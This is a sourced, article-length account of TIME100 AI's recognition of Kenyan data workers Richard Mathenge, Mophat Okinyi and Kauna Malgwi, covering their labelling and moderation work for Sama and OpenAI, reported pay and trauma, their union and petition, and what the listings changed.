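# TIME100 AI's recognition of the Kenyan data workers Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi

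## The labelling work for OpenAI and the workers' campaign before the first list

Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi are Kenyan data workers and labour organisers. In 2021 and 2022 both worked in Nairobi for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, on a project that supplied OpenAI with labelled examples of violent, hateful and sexually abusive text. OpenAI used the labels to keep such text out of ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Mathenge and Okinyi later spoke publicly about the job's pay and its psychological effects, and petitioned Kenya's Parliament over both. In September 2023, TIME magazine included Mathenge in the first TIME100 AI, its yearly list of the 100 people it judges most influential in artificial intelligence. It included Okinyi in the second list a year later.

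A data worker labels, sorts or checks the data behind an AI system, or moderates online content. Sama's Nairobi office did both kinds of work. Its labellers assigned categories to passages of text so that a model could learn the categories. A separate, larger group reviewed Facebook posts and decided what the platform should remove. Mathenge and Okinyi were labellers. The lawsuits against Facebook's owner, Meta, come from the Facebook moderators and concern their work, not the labelling for OpenAI. News reports usually call both groups "content moderators", so the two stories are easy to confuse.

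### How the labels became a filter

GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it reproduced some of the violence, sexism and racism in them. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the data by hand, the TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). OpenAI instead adopted a method from social media companies, which had trained separate AI systems to detect toxic language.

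From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of snippets of text, some containing graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. Sama's workers read each snippet and assigned it a category. The labelled examples were then used to train a detector that could recognise the same kinds of content in unlabelled text. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT, where it filtered toxic passages out of the chatbot's output before users saw them. It could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to both uses.

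OpenAI confirmed that the work was used to train a detector, but some later coverage describes the job differently. TheWrap, which ran the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's interview with Mathenge, presents it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people judge a model's answers and developers tune the model towards the preferred ones. The labour blog OnLabor (2023) wrote that workers flagged content in ChatGPT's responses. The workers cannot have been rating the finished chatbot, because Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

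OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Mathenge had worked in customer service before Sama hired him in 2021. He first identified people, vehicles and objects in lidar images (laser scans) for self-driving cars. Sama then moved him to the OpenAI work, where he led a team for nine hours a day, five days a week. His team's labels included child sexual abuse material, erotic sexual content, illegal content and nonsexual content. Okinyi was a quality analyst on the same team, a more senior labeller who checked the labels applied by junior staff, called agents. According to the biography accompanying Mathenge's film, *Data Workers Organizing*, he spent two years at Sama. The OpenAI text work took up about five months of that time, from November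 to March.

The workers and Sama disagree about the pace. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, each from around 100 to well over 1,000 words long. Sama put the figure at 70. Business Insider's *Content moderators who worked on ChatGPT say they were traumatized* (2023) reports that a former employee later told the Guardian it was up to 700 a day. At these rates, workers would have had between less than a minute and nearly eight minutes per passage. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

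Some passages were also hard to classify no matter how much time a worker had. In early March 2022, a worker had to label a story that opened with a rape and then became ambiguous about consent, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found her question in a project document with no reply beneath it.

### Reported harm to health

All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of an abusive scene he had read. Okinyi told Kantrowitz that repeated exposure had caused insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Kings Korodi, another former labeller, said he dreamed about the passages and bought what antidepressants he could afford.

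Perrigo, the reporter who broke the story, said in an interview for Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) that he had understood how images and videos might traumatise a Facebook moderator but took a while to see that reading text could do the same. A source eventually explained that the material accumulates over weeks and months until "you can't get rid of it".

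All the evidence comes from the workers' own accounts, and some of these colleagues later campaigned together. Perrigo's four sources, however, spoke anonymously and before the labellers had any public campaign.

Counselling is the most contested point. The four said that sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only in groups, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama called the claim about groups "incorrect" and said staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. Mathenge remembered that a counsellor who did turn up seemed unqualified to him, asking questions such as "What is your name?" OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered workers one-to-one counselling, limited their exposure to explicit content and let them opt out without penalty.

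### What the workers earned

Agents, who made up most of the three teams, received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of around $70 for the explicit content, and commission for speed and accuracy. Perrigo, who had seen payslips, put the total at $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, with up to $2 for a quality analyst who met every target. Sama said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which roles paid towards the top of that range. Mathenge recalled pay of about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

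| Who gave the figure | Amount per hour | What it measures | $12.50 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 | An agent's take-home pay, bonuses included | 8.7 to 9.5 |
| Perrigo | up to $2 | A quality analyst's take-home pay, all targets met | 6.25 at the top rate |
| Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 | After-tax pay across unspecified roles | 3.3 to 8.6 |
| Mathenge | about $1 | His recollection of what he and colleagues earned | about 12.5 |
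| OpenAI | $12.50 | The contract price for an hour of work | 1 |

The last row is the price OpenAI paid Sama. Kantrowitz reports that OpenAI "believed it was paying its Sama contractors" this amount, which could be read as a wage, but under the contracts the money went to Sama. Sama said the amount had to cover infrastructure, salaries, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the six-to-nine-fold gap that Perrigo reported between the price and workers' pay is not a profit margin. Workers received only about 11 to 16 per cent of the price on Perrigo's figures, and 12 to 30 per cent on Sama's. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for managing pay.

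Mathenge's dollar an hour may be the basic salary without the bonus, since $170 spread over 20 to 22 nine-hour shifts comes to between 86 and 94 cents an hour. This is conjecture, and as a team leader, he would presumably have earned more than an agent.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but at the time the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Agents earned less than that by Perrigo's figures, and the bottom of the range Sama gave him in January 2023, $1.46 to $3.74, was also below it. By August 2023 Business Insider, citing the Guardian, was reporting the same range simply as what the workers were paid.

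### From anonymous sources to a union

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400, some of which were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document. Within weeks Sama had cancelled all its OpenAI work, eight months ahead of schedule. It said OpenAI had added instructions covering illegal categories only after the pilot began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such material and had not opened the files. Managers gave four employees a different reason, citing Perrigo's earlier investigation into Sama's treatment of Facebook moderators, which TIME had published on 14 February. Both reasons could have played a part. Three days after that article, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

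The cancellation brought the labellers some relief, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller told Perrigo that staff had objected when managers announced the decision, because they relied on the work to support their families.

Perrigo learned of the OpenAI contract only after publishing the Facebook story, and ChatGPT came out while he was still reporting. The chatbot was already famous when his article appeared on 18 January 2023. The article drew on the interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and it broke the story of Mathenge and Okinyi's project in the magazine that would later honour them. Trade sites such as BigDATAwire were summarising his findings within two days.

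Facebook's moderators had started organising earlier. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content for Sama, tried to form a union called the Alliance in 2019, and Sama fired him. On 1 May 2023 Motaung addressed a meeting at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi, where workers voted to register the African Content Moderators Union, though registration itself was still to come. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that supports the moderators' court cases, and Superrr Lab, a German non-profit, paid for the event. TIME and Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023) both put attendance at more than 150, while Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* put it at 200.

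Former ChatGPT labellers were a new presence at the meeting, where they joined moderators of Facebook and TikTok. Mathenge spoke for the labellers under his own name. He said that until then people had treated those "powering the AI revolution" as lesser than moderators, though their work was just as important and also dangerous.

Mathenge told his story at length in Kantrowitz (2023), *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, first published on 19 May. Okinyi spoke on the record in the same article. Mathenge said he and his colleagues were "very proud" of what they had done for ChatGPT's safety, and Okinyi said he felt good seeing so many people use it. They objected to the terms on which Sama and OpenAI had obtained their work.

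### The petition to Parliament

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi and two other former ChatGPT workers, Alex Mwaura Kairu and Bill Kelvin Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament. They said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not adequately describe the job, as Musau (2023) reported in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. The four also reported post-traumatic stress disorder, paranoia, depression, anxiety, insomnia and sexual dysfunction.

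The petitioners wanted the Assembly's Public Petitions Committee to investigate working conditions at Sama and other companies doing outsourced moderation and AI work in Kenya, and to examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young workers. They wanted companies that contributed to exploitation to lose their licences. They also asked for a law on outsourcing harmful technology work, an amendment to the Employment Act to protect outsourced staff, and a change to occupational health law to recognise exposure to harmful content as a hazard. These legal changes would have applied well beyond the work for OpenAI, including to the Facebook moderators.

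The petitioners made two claims that were stronger than other testimony supports. They said they had received no psychosocial support throughout the contract, but Mathenge had told Kantrowitz that the support was poor. They also said they had been sent home when the contract ended abruptly. That may well be true of these four, but Perrigo found that most of the team had moved to other projects.

In its reply to ITWeb Africa, reported in *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, OpenAI acknowledged "challenging work" and said it set its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not address the specific health claims. Sama told The Standard that it had left content moderation in March 2023 and had not completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI. The work Sama called a pilot had involved three contracts and several months of deliveries.

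Some coverage treated the petition as a lawsuit. Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* does so in its title, although its text describes a request for a government investigation. The difference matters because a court has to dispose of a case somehow, while a petition can lapse without a decision.

The ChatGPT workers' petition seems never to have reached the House. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025) lists 86 petitions that did so between November 2022 and April 2025, and the workers' petition is not among them. Nor is it among the first hundred entries of the Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), which run to December 2025. The numbering of the 2023 petitions has gaps, so the Assembly may have received and numbered some that never came before the House. The House did consider other technology petitions in this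 period. A request to ban TikTok in Kenya came before it on 15 August 2023; the committee reported in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. A petition from motorcycle-taxi and delivery riders who work through apps went from presentation to adoption in less than seven months, in 2024 and 2025. There is no sign that the labellers' petition led to a committee report or a change in the law.

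It did better as publicity. The Wall Street Journal devoted a podcast episode to the labellers that July, and on 2 August the Guardian published a long report by Niamh Rowe (2023), *'It's destroyed me completely'*, which opens with Okinyi and the images that come into his mind when he is alone or about to sleep. In a passage of the report quoted by Jerz's Literacy Weblog, the petitioners put the number of workers on the OpenAI account at 51, while Perrigo's figure was about three dozen. On 29 August, nine days before TIME published its first AI list, Columbia Journalism Review ran its interview with Perrigo. He said that OpenAI had been right to build protections into the chatbot and that it was a shame Sama had handled the work as it did.

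## Whom TIME named, when, and the reasons it gave

TIME included Richard Mathenge in its first TIME100 AI list, published on 7 September 2023. *TIME100 AI Spotlights Diverse Leaders In AI Influencers List* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) gives his title as "Organizer at African Content Moderators Union". Mophat Okinyi was on the second list, published on 5 September 2024. UrbanGeekz (2024) gives his title as "Chairperson, Content Moderators Union", a shorter name for the same union. The second list also included Kauna Malgwi, a Nigerian who had moderated Facebook content for Sama and who led the union's Nigeria chapter.

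| Honouree | Date of list | Role at the time | Earlier work for Sama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Mathenge | 7 September 2023 | Organiser in the union | Led a team labelling text for OpenAI |
| Mophat Okinyi | 5 September 2024 | Chairperson of the union | Checked labels on the OpenAI project |
| Kauna Malgwi | 5 September 2024 | Leader of the union's Nigeria chapter | Moderated Facebook |

Some later accounts merge the 2023 and 2024 lists. Blockchain.News' *AI Ethics Leaders from Africa Recognized on TIME100* (2025) puts Mathenge, Okinyi and Malgwi all on the 2023 list. However, TIME's profiles of Okinyi and Malgwi are dated 5 September 2024, and Pulse Uganda's *Meet the 11 Africans named among the 100 most influential people* (2023), a rundown of the Africans on the first list, includes only Mathenge of the three. The Blockchain.News item is based on a social media post by Timnit Gebru,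 an AI ethics researcher whom TIME had listed in 2023. The site's summary of her post gives no year, and the wrong date appears only in the commentary that follows. That commentary also credits Mathenge and Okinyi with "advancing AI technologies", which is not why TIME chose either of them.

### How TIME chose

In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, a letter published with the first list, TIME's editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs (2023) wrote that the magazine's editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. They assembled hundreds of nominations, narrowed them to the final list, and interviewed nearly everyone on it.

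Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said TIME wanted to highlight industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions about AI, and innovators using AI on social problems. Mathenge fits best in the second group, though loosely, since he came to those questions by working for an OpenAI contractor.

Jacobs did not define influence or publish any measure of it, so nobody outside the magazine can check why Mathenge made the final hundred and another nominee did not. Jacobs called the group "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI's development. Such a map can include someone with little power of his own if he represents a part of the industry that the editors want readers to see.

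For the second list, TIME (2024) said its staff, led by Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed, had interviewed their sources and consulted people from the first list. Mathenge may have been consulted and may have suggested Okinyi or Malgwi, but TIME did not say whom it asked. Ninety-one of the 100 members in 2024 were new, so at most nine people from the first list returned, and a person's absence from the second is weak evidence that their influence had declined.

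Jacobs was more open about the list's purpose in 2024, when he said he wanted to put people like Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, "in dialogue" with people like Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee who criticises the company. By then TIME had gathered honourees at events in San Francisco and Dubai. A labour organiser suits a list with this purpose, whatever the size of his union.

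TIME sorted the honourees into leaders, innovators, thinkers and shapers. In *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list, highlighting key figures*, Wu (2024) counted 15 leaders, 25 innovators, 24 thinkers and 36 shapers that year. Okinyi and Malgwi appear to have been shapers, judging by the file names of their portraits on TIME's website. The first shapers listed in 2023 were Alondra Nelson, a policy adviser; Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's AI taskforce; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

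### What TIME said about Mathenge

Two reports from the following week quote TIME's entry on Mathenge. The first, *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (Musau, 2023), was published by the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital on 11 September. It reports that he told TIME that "we were dealing with serious trauma" and that he and his colleagues had an obligation to go to Parliament. He added that the human workers behind AI "are being treated as trash".

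The second report, published a day later by People of Color in Tech, repeats the remark about trauma and also mentions TIME's January investigation, the union vote in May and the petition in July. Pulse Uganda published a summary without quotation marks, though parts of it may be TIME's own wording. It says Mathenge belonged to the team "drafted to help iron out" ChatGPT's flaws, and that he "went public" as one of 150 workers who voted for the union. It calls the union a "cross-company effort" to improve conditions for people doing outsourced work for large technology companies.

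Together, these accounts give three reasons for Mathenge's listing: his work on ChatGPT, his public part in founding the union, and his petition. None mentions a pay rise, a collective agreement or a new law. The list came out four months after the union vote and two months after the petition. TIME appears to have honoured him for speaking out and organising, before either had brought results.

Musau also reports that TIME praised Mathenge "for championing the human labour that makes large language models safer to use". Jacobs used nearly the same words about workers in general in his editor's letter, where he wrote that there were people behind every advance in AI, among them the "often obscured human labor that makes large language models safer to use". He named several honourees, including Altman, the campaigner Sneha Revanur and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, but not Mathenge.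 Unless TIME repeated the phrase in its entry on Mathenge, Musau turned a general remark into praise for him.

The remark is still of some use as evidence because Mathenge's team did the work Jacobs described. Jacobs mentioned that work in the opening paragraph of his letter, so the people behind the filters were part of how TIME presented the whole list. Musau's other descriptions are less accurate. He calls the honourees the world's "top innovators" in AI and says TIME recognised Mathenge for advancing AI's influence across the world, but Mathenge had become known for criticising how an AI company and its contractor treated their workers.

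### The profile of Okinyi

Perrigo's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024), published by TIME, begins, "At great personal cost, Mophat Okinyi helped to make ChatGPT a success." It then describes the labelling work and reports Okinyi's account of low pay, mental health problems and his wife leaving him.

Most of the profile's case for Okinyi's influence concerns what he did afterwards. Perrigo wrote that Okinyi blew the whistle on conditions at Sama, helped start the first union in Africa designed to protect AI data workers, and became its chairperson. Under him the union had grown to more than 400 workers at several companies. It was still unregistered 16 months after the vote to form it, and Okinyi was steering it through what Perrigo called Kenya's "slow bureaucracy". The profile does not mention the petition to Parliament, one of TIME's reasons for listing Mathenge a year earlier.

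BusinessLIVE's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights in union move*, published on 16 October 2023, reports that organisers already put the union's membership at about 400. If that figure and Perrigo's are both right, nearly all the growth came in the union's first five and a half months, and membership hardly changed over the next eleven. Both figures probably come from the union itself. Perrigo also compared the membership with an estimate that the world's data labellers number in the millions. Even if there were only one million, 400 members would be 0.04 per cent of them. TIME's argument for choosing Okinyi therefore has to be that his union was the first of its kind, since he did not lead a large share of the workforce.

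The profile included replies from both companies. OpenAI had said it was unaware of the working conditions at Sama and no longer used the contractor. A Sama spokesperson said that claims of mental health problems or family breakdown "were not brought to our attention during the time of employment", and that counselling was available at all times. This reply did not address whether Okinyi fell ill. Perrigo had reported the same dispute over counselling in January 2023, and the profile added no new evidence for either side.

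### The profile of Malgwi

Malgwi took a different route into the union, according to Perrigo in TIME's *Kauna Malgwi* (2024). She fled northern Nigeria in 2012, when the Islamist group Boko Haram was attacking universities like hers, and later finished her education in Kenya. In 2019 she took what she thought was a call-centre job with Sama. She says the job turned out to be moderating Facebook, which meant watching videos of atrocities, rapes and suicides. Sama disputes this and says everyone understood the work before starting.

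She lost the job in 2023, along with around 260 others, when Sama stopped moderating for Meta. A Kenyan court later ruled that Meta was the moderators' primary employer, and Meta was appealing when the profile appeared. Sama said it had ended the contract for business reasons unrelated to an earlier whistleblower's allegations.

Perrigo explained that Malgwi, who did not label text for ChatGPT, belonged on a list about AI because the moderators' decisions had helped Meta train systems to detect similar content. He called her one of the leading voices on the "invisible data work" behind advanced AI. In Nigeria, she was teaching young people their rights before they signed contracts with technology companies. She told Perrigo this was vital because Meta and others were looking for contractors outside Kenya after the lawsuits there.

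Perrigo also credited Malgwi with influencing European law. In February 2024 she testified at the European Parliament about her insomnia and paranoia, and about her pride in having reported terrorist content before attacks could happen. Two months later the Parliament passed the Platform Work Directive, on the employment status of people such as Uber drivers and content moderators in the European Union. This is the most concrete political result in either profile, but the case for her influence is weak because it rests on the order of events. Perrigo quoted no legislator who said that her testimony had changed the text or anyone's vote. Because she works outside the EU, she would not benefit directly from the law.

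### Who founded Techworker Community Africa, and when

TIME reported in September 2024 that Okinyi had separately founded a non-governmental organisation, Techworker Community Africa, that year with his own small savings. It teaches students and AI workers in Africa about their rights, tries to steer them away from insecure short-term jobs, and campaigns for better pay and psychological support. Okinyi told Perrigo that workers were easy to exploit because nobody had told them their rights.

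Techworker Community Africa lists five founders on its website: Okinyi, Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. Korodi is also a former labeller. But Okinyi called himself "Founder and CEO" in CERECK's *AI, digital colonialism & social mobilization in Africa*, an interview from December 2024. Both accounts could be true if the five started the group together and Okinyi paid to set up the NGO or took charge of it, though this is a guess. TIME's wording leaves out the other four.

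TIME's profile is the only source for the organisation's founding year of 2024, so the date is less certain than the names. On its website, the organisation calls itself a "newly-formed NGO" but gives no date of launch or registration. The page links to a Wall Street Journal podcast, presumably the July 2023 episode about the labellers, so it is probably no older than that. This is consistent with a founding in either late 2023 or 2024. In either case, Mathenge's 2023 title was that of a union organiser, and the reports that quote his entry do not mention the new group.

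The profile doesn't mention that the group is also a business. Its website describes an NGO, a for-profit data agency and a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members usually vote and hold funds through a blockchain). The group offers clients teams of "1-4000+ workers", including data workers and content moderators, and promises results "quickly and affordably". Its founders may well intend to show that this work can be done on fairer terms, but the group both campaigns on behalf of data workers and sells their labour.

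Its size is uncertain too. The group describes itself on its website as a collective of more than 4,000, and Okinyi gave the same figure in his interview with CERECK. But CERECK wrote in its introduction that the group represents more than 400 workers. The smaller number matches the union's membership, so CERECK may have confused the two organisations or dropped a zero.

### TIME's own stake in the story

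Before TIME recognized these three people, it had broken the story of the OpenAI contract, and Perrigo had been reporting on Sama's Nairobi office since early 2022. The Orwell Foundation's *Billy Perrigo* page lists his work shortlisted for its journalism prize, including "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop" and a follow-up about a pay rise for the moderators after TIME's investigation. He then wrote both 2024 profiles.

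TIME's reporters took part in the selection and already knew the story, which helps to explain how a handful of workers from one Nairobi office came to the editors' attention. This does not show that Perrigo proposed any of the three, or that their places were undeserved. But the listings do not independently confirm what the workers said, so they add no evidence of the low pay or the trauma beyond TIME's own reporting.

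Both 2024 profiles end with a disclosure that investors in Sama include Salesforce, the software company whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns and co-chairs TIME. In 2023 Jacobs had disclosed more broadly that Benioff, his wife Lynne and Salesforce had all invested in AI companies, and said that TIME had noted this where relevant. TIME published allegations against Sama three times, counting the January 2023 investigation, and then honoured people who had made them, which is fair evidence against interference on Sama's behalf. The disclosure does not give the size of Salesforce's stake, and it is not evidence that Benioff had any part in choosing the honourees.

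TIME may have had another conflict of interest. In its 2024 letter, it said that media companies like itself were partnering with leading AI companies to explore new business models. The letter does not name the partners, and the disclosure under Okinyi's profile covers only Sama.

### The company on the lists

Mathenge shared the first list with executives from companies that bought or sold the kind of work he had done. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had bought the labels, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju. It also includes Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers.

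TIME also chose Manu Chopra, who runs Karya, an Indian non-profit that commissions data work from poor communities. Karya pays at least $5 an hour, according to The American Bazaar (2023), and pays workers again whenever a company licenses their data. That minimum is about three and a half times the take-home pay Perrigo reported for Sama's agents, although the two figures are for different countries and kinds of work. Perrigo had written a cover story about Karya that July, so TIME already knew of Chopra, too, from its own reporting on data work.

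Executives and founders were still the largest group. The American Bazaar counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the first list, and 41 women and nonbinary people. Pulse Uganda listed eleven Africans, several of whom worked for American or British companies. One of them, Kate Kallot, founded Amini, a Nairobi company that uses satellite images and AI to collect environmental data.

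The union had two places on the 2024 list, up from one in 2023, but Jacobs no longer mentioned the people who label data in the editor's letter. Jacobs wrote instead about the power of a few large technology companies, the departure of safety leaders from OpenAI, and uses of AI in medicine and robotics. All three organisers named in the two years came from the same union and had worked for Sama.

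## Reactions to the listings and their effect on data-worker advocacy

The listings drew little public reaction. Most of the coverage repeated TIME's own text, and Kenyan outlets focused on different people from the first list. Musau put Mathenge in the headline and introduced him as the 38-year-old organiser of a new union. Kenyans.co.ke's *Worldcoin Billionaire Named Most Powerful in AI Amid Controversy* covered the same list but focused on Sam Altman and did not mention Mathenge. Many Kenyans knew Altman as a co-founder of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that had scanned people's irises in Kenya until the government banned its activities there. TIME had called him "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today" in passing, and the site reported this as if it were an award. The article also discussed ChatGPT's success without mentioning the Kenyans who had labelled text for it.

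This news judgement is easy to understand. Worldcoin's other co-founder, Alex Blania, had appeared before a committee of Kenya's National Assembly the day before TIME published the list. After about two months of controversy, the Assembly had an ad hoc committee investigating Worldcoin, but the labellers' petition seems never to have reached the House.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher on the first list, wrote in a Twitter post quoted by People of Color in Tech that she was honoured to appear with friends and colleagues, but "also along with some of the worst people. May their influence wane." She named nobody, and the remark was not about Mathenge. She was objecting to the mixture of critics and executives, which TIME's editor presented a year later as the point of the list. The same article quotes delighted posts from two other honourees, the artist Linda Dounia Rebeiz and the campaigner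 Sneha Revanur. Its only quotation from Mathenge is a remark from his TIME interview.

Okinyi's 2024 listing got similar treatment. People of Color in Tech (2024) and UrbanGeekz included him in round-ups of honourees, but parts of the two articles match almost word for word, so they hardly count as separate coverage. In Nigeria, BellaNaija's *Chinasa T. Okolo Named Among TIME100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* led with Okolo, a computer scientist at the Brookings Institution, rather than Malgwi.

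Mathenge, Okinyi and their union do not appear to have issued statements about the listings, though any of them may have posted on social media. Sama and OpenAI do not seem to have commented on the listings either. Sama's replies in the 2024 profiles address the allegations, not TIME's decision to honour the workers who made them.

Gebru returned to the subject in August 2025, in the post that Blockchain.News summarised, probably in response to TIME's third list. Besides the three organisers, she mentioned the Data Labelers Association, a newer Kenyan group. On the same day, the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, announced in *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that TIME had chosen Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist who studies data workers.

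### Did the listings raise the advocates' profile?

TIME was looking for people with growing influence, who would probably have received more attention in the following years even without being listed. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot prove that a listing had an effect, though it can show which events happened too early for a listing to have caused them.

| Possible effect | Before the person's listing | After it |
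|---|---|---|
| Press attention | January to August 2023: TIME, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian report on the labellers | December 2024: CERECK interviews Okinyi |
| Invitations and credentials | May 2023: Mathenge speaks at the union's founding meeting. February 2024: Malgwi testifies at the European Parliament | Mathenge and Okinyi join a Sundance Collab panel, with the TIME title in their biographies |
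| Organising strength | May 2023: more than 150 workers vote to form the union | September 2024: the union has just over 400 members and is still unregistered |

The press had covered the labellers well before TIME honoured any of them. Futurism's Maggie Harrison Dupré quoted Mathenge when she covered the union vote. Techworker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press* page lists eight pieces of coverage, at least four of them published before the first TIME100 AI list: TIME's January investigation, TechCrunch's report on the petition, the Wall Street Journal's podcast and the Guardian's report. The page includes neither founder's TIME100 AI entry. This is some evidence that the listings did not bring the group much of its publicity, although the page may be out of date.

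Reporters continued to write about Kenyan data workers after 2024, and some workers could evidently get international coverage without TIME's endorsement. Two of the more substantial pieces centre on men who were on neither of the first two lists. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) profiles James Oyange, a former moderator who had expected a customer service job. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) draws on an interview with Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company. He then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots, switching between personas on an algorithm's instructions. Asia told Koebler that the work left him unable to be intimate with his wife.

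Publicity can also harm organisers' job prospects. Oyange, the secretary of the committee that organised the union, told Nonprofit Quarterly that he applied for a job in 2023 and heard nothing after the recruiter approved him. A contact at the company later told him that it could not hire him because his name was "all over the internet" as a campaigner for workers' rights. Oyange's account of the reason is second-hand, and the publicity came from the union campaign, but a place on a global list could create the same difficulty for any organiser who still needed work in outsourcing.

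### Invitations and credentials

The clearest later use of the TIME listing is in speaker biographies. Mathenge's biography on Sundance Collab, the Sundance Institute's learning site for filmmakers, includes it among his accolades, along with a place in the "Top 100 Kenyans 2023". Okinyi's biography there says TIME recognised him for "his impact on the future of artificial intelligence". Such a listing helps an organiser because audiences who have never heard of a Nairobi union will recognise the magazine.

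There is less evidence that the title brought either man invitations. The Sundance panel discussed Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, and Mathenge and Okinyi were on it because they had taken part in the film, as had the other two panellists, Miceli and Krystal Kauffman. Mathenge's biography says he has received invitations from around the world, but attributes them to his campaigning.

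The biography also calls him "a global AI policy maker working with Partnership on AI", a non-profit that publishes recommendations on how organisations should develop and use AI. This is the only policy role that turns up for either man. The biography does not say what the role involves or when it began, so it may have started before the listing. "Policy maker" is a generous description, since Partnership on AI can recommend policies but not impose them.

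Malgwi, by contrast, spoke at the European Parliament seven months before TIME listed her, and TIME gave the testimony as a reason for choosing her. Mathenge's listing, five months before she spoke, might have made the union better known in Brussels, but there is no evidence that it contributed to her invitation. Malgwi judged her influence by changes in Nigeria, where she said workers were becoming less afraid of losing their jobs for raising concerns. That influence also came from work she had done before the listing.

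### Membership, registration and money

Only the union's early growth is consistent with a listing having helped it recruit. TIME published Mathenge's listing about five and a half weeks before organisers claimed 400 members in October 2023, so some of those members could have joined because of it. However, there is no membership figure from that summer for comparison, and the number of people who voted at one meeting does not show how many were members. There is also no later figure to show whether Okinyi's listing made a difference.

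The union needed the Kenyan government to register it. About a year after the vote, Oyange told Nonprofit Quarterly that the union had drafted its constitution and submitted its promoter certificate, an early step in registration, but the ministry had not replied. He said officials saw the outsourcing companies as investors who created jobs, and feared that a union would drive others away. Managers from those companies had begun posting pictures of themselves with cabinet secretaries. He also said the companies had accused the workers of trying to damage their image. If his account is right, the government was worried about how the union looked to foreign companies, so favourable attention from an American magazine may not have helped the application.

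There is no sign that the union has registered since. In March 2025, Cockerell described Oyange as still trying to organise a union of digital workers. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* includes the union among organisations that moderators "are beginning to establish". The paper must date from 2025 or later because it mentions the Data Labelers Association.

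Working conditions did not clearly improve either. Oyange thought the union's announcement, four months before the first list, might have slightly improved conditions in one market for a while. But he said conditions had generally worsened since, especially after two large outsourcing companies, Majorel and Teleperformance, merged.

No grant or donation is known to have followed either listing. Foxglove and Superrr Lab, which paid for the union's founding meeting, were supporting the workers before the first listing, and Okinyi paid for Techworker Community Africa out of his savings.

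It is hard to establish what that organisation has done since 2024. The organisation does not seem to have published how many people it has trained, what contracts it has won as a supplier of data workers, or whether any employer has changed its terms as a result. Its visible activity consists mainly of its founders' interviews and public appearances. A small group with little money might well do useful training without documenting it, so the lack of published records does not prove inactivity.

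### The Data Labelers Association

The Data Labelers Association offers a rough comparison because it campaigns for similar workers in the same city and its leaders started without a TIME listing. Its president, Joan Kinyua, was not on the 2023 or 2024 list, and the note introducing her in *Human Capital*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute (Kinyua, 2026), mentions no later listing. The association started months before the 2025 list came out, so a place on that list could not explain its founding.

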